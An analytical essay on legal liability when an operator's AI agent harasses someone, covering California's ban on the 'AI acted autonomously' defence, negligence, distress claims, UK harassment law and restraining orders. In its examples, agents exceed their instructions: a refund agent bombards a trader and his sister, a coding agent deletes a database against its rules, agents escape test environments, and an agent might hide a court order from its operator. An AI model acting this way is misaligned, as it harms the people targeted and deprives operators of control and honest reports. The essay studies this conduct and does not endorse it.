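A trader who cannot prove a crime may still be able to sue the operator for negligence, or ask a judge to order that the messages stop. Civil claimants usually need only show that their account is more likely than not, and several claims do not depend on the defendant's intent. California no longer allows an operator's most natural defence, that the software acted on its own.

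### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the section includes the word "used", it covers an individual who sets an agent to recover $180 as well as the company that built the agent. The section began as Assembly Bill 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

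Legislators banned the argument pre-emptively. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully, and its only example of an attempt, by Air Canada, failed. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

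Under these exceptions, the operator in version A can still argue that nobody in their position would have expected the agent to send 64 messages. They cannot argue that they are not responsible because the agent decided to send them, although both arguments rely on much the same facts. The section is less than a year old, so judges have had little chance to distinguish between the two.

The operator can also blame the developer for supplying an agent with no message limit. In California, each defendant generally pays only their own share of damages for distress. If a jury awarded the trader $10,000 for distress and put 70% of the fault on the developer, the operator would owe $3,000. The trader would have to recover the rest from the developer, which may be impossible if the agent is free software written by volunteers.

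Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, including any required intent. California's civil claim for stalking, in section 1708.7 of the same code, requires a pattern of conduct intended to follow, alarm, harass or keep watch on the plaintiff. The operator in version A would answer, "I wanted my $180 back." The operator would be denying intent without mentioning the AI's autonomy, so section 1714.46 would not bar that answer. The section also does not apply to prosecutions.

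Utah passed a similar rule in 2024. A business that breaks a statute enforced by the state's consumer protection division cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. Utah's criminal code also covers a person who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit an offence, but it does not clearly cover an operator who prompted the AI to do something lawful.

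### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejects the same excuse. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that people do not hold a tool responsible for carrying out an instruction, and said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed it following instructions. *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents the remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents.

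Describing agents as obedient tools is too simple. Nobody told the refund agent to write to the trader's sister. Brinsa describes another case, from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted a small software company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke the company's written safety rules, but it did so with an access token that the company had left accessible to it. Similarly, the refund agent could contact people only because the operator had given it three accounts. It is easier to defend holding people responsible for the access they give an agent than for their instructions to it.

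No rule or court decision backs the remarks. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but its written proposal on AI from July 2026 concerns a different issue. In it, FTC staff describe how companies might deceive consumers by distorting their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the proposal, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it deceived people. The agency therefore does not need to prove intent, but the trader cannot sue under the FTC Act and could only complain to the agency.

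A complaint about the company in version C would be the most likely to succeed. The FTC's chairman has been reluctant to blame developers for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool, and in 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He has become more assertive since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, partly over agents that left their test environments.

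### Negligence

A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. The trader's main difficulty would be showing that their loss is of that kind.

At first sight, the operator clearly owes the trader a duty. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that English law requires reasonable care towards "neighbours", the people one's actions closely affect. The trader is a neighbour in this sense because the operator chose the trader as the agent's target.

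But the trader's injury is distress, and courts restrict claims for distress alone. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people sued because they feared cancer after a company's toxic waste reached their water. The California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. A claimant must usually show that the defendant breached some other duty or had taken on responsibility for the claimant's emotional state, as a doctor might. In England, the claimant needs a recognised psychiatric illness. Judges fear that without such limits, people could sue over every careless remark. The European think tank interface also points out that immaterial harm from AI agents can be hard to identify, which makes it difficult to prove.

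The trader's negligence claim would therefore probably fail in all three versions, however careless the operator was. Losing income because the agent's public comments drove customers away would not change this, since negligence seldom covers financial loss without injury or property damage. If the trader developed a depressive illness, a claim under English law would become possible, and the court would then examine what the operator had done.

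American judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. As an invented example, suppose an operator needs a minute, worth 50 cents, to set a message limit, and one unsupervised agent in 200 bombards somebody, typically doing $2,000 of harm. P × L is then $10, twenty times the burden of setting the limit. Leaving out the limit would still be careless if such incidents were ten times rarer, because P × L would be $1.

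A target cannot recover damages under the formula if the agent's operator took every sensible precaution. If the operator had set a limit of three messages and the agent had opened a new account to get around it, the operator would not have been negligent and the trader would bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to other people.

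### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The formula also assumes that the operator could have known roughly how likely the harm was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* questions whether users can foresee much of what an agent does, because it may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. But the paper says the steps needed to complete a task may be foreseeable, and predicts that users will face more liability as the dangers of agents become better known.

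*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions already put such harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". That is convincing for the company in version C, which sells the service and should follow news about its own industry, but less so for someone who installed an agent last week. Most of the well-known incidents also involved hacking or deleted data, so a person who had read about them might still not expect dozens of polite reminders. Chris Boyd's 500 unwanted messages would be a better warning of that kind of harm.

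Several legal scholars think that existing law can handle these cases. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that tort rules are flexible enough, provided courts do not treat AI systems as agents without principals. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), the retired judge Brian MacKenzie reaches a similar conclusion about negligence. Courts could apply the existing rules by asking whether AI failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this approach helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide the blame between several parties, such as an operator who set a vague goal and a developer who left out a limit.

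*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for changing the law. Abungu expects AI developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way. He replies that developers made agents opaque and unpredictable by choosing accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, and that they should not benefit from that choice in court.

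*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* therefore recommends relaxing foreseeability, mainly at the duty stage. Courts would keep existing rules that already favour claimants. They would also apply clear general categories that favour claimants where judges now examine the detailed facts to decide whether a duty exists. To keep liability from spreading too far, foreseeability would remain a factual question when courts decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm.

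This would make less difference to the trader than it might seem. California's courts already consider duty in broad categories, so Abungu's first recommendation would change little there. His argument also depends on developers' design choices, which the refund operator did not make. Above all, it is limited to personal injury. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence claims against developers of large AI models also concerns physical injury. Relaxing the foreseeability requirement would not help someone whose only injury is distress unless courts also relaxed the limits on claims for distress.

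### Reckless distress and defective products

American law has a separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which also covers recklessness despite its name. The claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that it caused severe distress, and that the defendant either intended the distress or recklessly disregarded the likelihood of causing it.

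The operator in version A was not reckless. The operator in version B may well have been, and the dispute would then be over whether the conduct was outrageous, which courts take to mean intolerable in a civilised community. Courteous reminders about a real debt hardly seem to qualify, but dozens more after a plea to stop, plus a message to the trader's sister, make a stronger case. The equivalent English claim is narrower, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015) that it requires intent and that recklessness is not enough. English claimants rarely need that claim, because the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 allows damages for anxiety under the "ought to know" standard.

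A target can also sue the developer for defective design or inadequate warnings. An agent that ignores requests to stop is a plausible example of defective design. Courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product, but some are now more willing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York judge refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims over the design of an algorithm. The developer's own files may help prove such a claim. According to *Operational Agency*, courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to show which hazards they knew about.

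*Agents of Chaos* mentions another possibility, unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a developer give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense. It notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents.

Product liability normally compensates physical injury or damaged property, so distress is again hard to claim for. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A target might therefore be able to claim against a company that sells an agent but not against volunteers who give one away.

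### Harassment defined by effect

British equality law defines harassment without requiring intent or even carelessness. Under section 26 of the Equality Act 2010, a person harasses someone by engaging in unwanted conduct that relates to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and has the "purpose or effect" of violating their dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. The effect is enough even if the person meant no harm. In judging the effect, the court considers how the victim saw the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

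Suppose an energy company uses an AI agent to chase late bills, and one customer's account notes mention a speech impairment. The agent keeps mentioning the impairment in its messages, apparently to explain why it is writing instead of phoning, and the customer finds this humiliating. The customer would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to humiliate them or knew what the agent was writing, but would have to persuade the court to treat the messages as the company's conduct.

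Section 26 would not help the trader. The 64 messages are unrelated to a protected characteristic, and the Act applies only in certain settings, including work, education, housing and the provision of services. In the provision of services, it protects customers from the businesses that serve them, but here the customer's agent is pestering the business. Section 26 would not cover MJ Rathbun's post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice against AI either, because being human is not a protected characteristic.

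These restrictions make a test based on effect tolerable, much as Regulation F's ban on oppressive conduct is tolerable because it applies only to debt collectors. If the test applied to everyone, a person could be liable for a single clumsy message they had no reason to think would hurt anyone.

### Restraining orders

A trader who mainly wants the messages to stop may care more about a restraining order than about damages. A restraining order forbids a named person to harass or contact someone. California's conditions for granting one differ considerably from those in England and Wales.

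| | California, Code of Civil Procedure 527.6 | England and Wales, Protection from Harassment Act 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | A "knowing and willful" course of conduct | Knows or ought to know that it is harassment |
| Purpose | The conduct serves no legitimate purpose | The defendant can show that the conduct was reasonable |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not |
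| Longest order | Five years, renewable | No fixed limit |
| Maximum penalty for breach | One year in jail and a $1,000 fine | Five years in prison |

Section 527.6 also covers violence and credible threats of violence. A course of conduct must seriously alarm, annoy or harass the petitioner and cause substantial emotional distress that a reasonable person would also have suffered. The acts can span any period, "however short", so five days is long enough. A judge must rule on a request for a temporary order the day it is filed or the next court day, and normally holds a full hearing within about three weeks.

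A California petitioner need not prove that the operator wanted to cause distress, but must still prove a mental element, that the conduct was "knowing and willful". The operator in version A did not knowingly pursue the trader. If they switched the agent off on day five, there would also be no future harm to prevent. In *Russell v. Douvan* (2003), a California appeal court held that these orders are meant to prevent harm that is likely to happen again, not to punish past conduct. In version B the trader has a reasonable case, although the operator would argue that seeking the refund was a legitimate purpose. A judge may want to be sure before making the order, because California prohibits a person subject to one from owning a gun.

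An order can bind the operator but not the agent, which is not a person. California judges can forbid someone to contact the petitioner "either directly or indirectly", which easily covers contact through software. They can also forbid other specified behaviour if needed to make the order work, so a judge could probably bar the operator from running any agent that can write to the trader. For good cause, the order can also protect named family members, perhaps including the sister.

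Even an unsuccessful application can help the trader, because the operator has to receive the court papers, which describe the messages and the trader's distress. If the operator knew nothing before but leaves the agent running afterwards, they are in the same position as in version B, and the trader has a dated record of when the operator found out.

Once an order is in force, a prosecutor no longer has to show that anyone meant to harass. California punishes an "intentional and knowing" breach. An operator who reads the order and leaves the agent running has chosen to let the forbidden contact continue, and a court would very probably convict. The same should be true of an operator who starts a new agent with the same goal without excluding the trader. But if the operator blocks the trader's addresses and the agent finds another way to write to the trader, the breach is neither intentional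 nor knowing. In England, where the offence is breaching an injunction "without reasonable excuse", that operator could offer the block as an excuse.

A company has fewer excuses for breaking a court order. In a 1994 case about suppliers of ready-mixed concrete, the House of Lords held companies in contempt of court because employees had made deals that a court order prohibited, even though management had told them not to. That ruling concerned human employees, but if an English court extended it to software, the company in version C would break an order whenever one of its agents wrote to the trader again, whatever its managers had intended.

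English criminal courts can also make a restraining order against a defendant they have just acquitted, if the order is necessary to protect someone from harassment by that defendant. A court could therefore order an operator to keep their agent away from the target, even if the operator was acquitted because the prosecution could not prove what they knew.

### When nobody knows who the operator is

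All of these claims and orders need a defendant. American claimants can sue an unnamed "Doe" and then ask the court to order companies to disclose who was behind an account. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, judges usually want to see some evidence for the claim first. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeal court refused to let a company executive identify someone who had insulted her on a message board, because she had not shown that the posts were defamatory. The target of a post like MJ Rathbun's would have to present such evidence before seeking a name from GitHub.

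Asking the platform to remove the posts may not work either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won an undefended case against a former client over online reviews, but the California Supreme Court held that the lawyer could not force Yelp to remove them, because federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

English judges can make orders against "persons unknown" described by their conduct, such as controlling a particular email account, but there must be a way to notify them of the case. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to allow a claim against an unidentified hit-and-run driver, partly because nobody could notify the driver of the proceedings. A judge can permit service on an anonymous account holder by email or through social media.

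A court order emailed to an AI agent would go to an inbox that perhaps only the agent reads. The agent might summarise the order for its operator, as MJ Rathbun reported the angry reaction to its post, or it might file the order with other complaints without telling the operator. A judge asked to punish the operator for disobeying the order would want evidence that a person had seen it.
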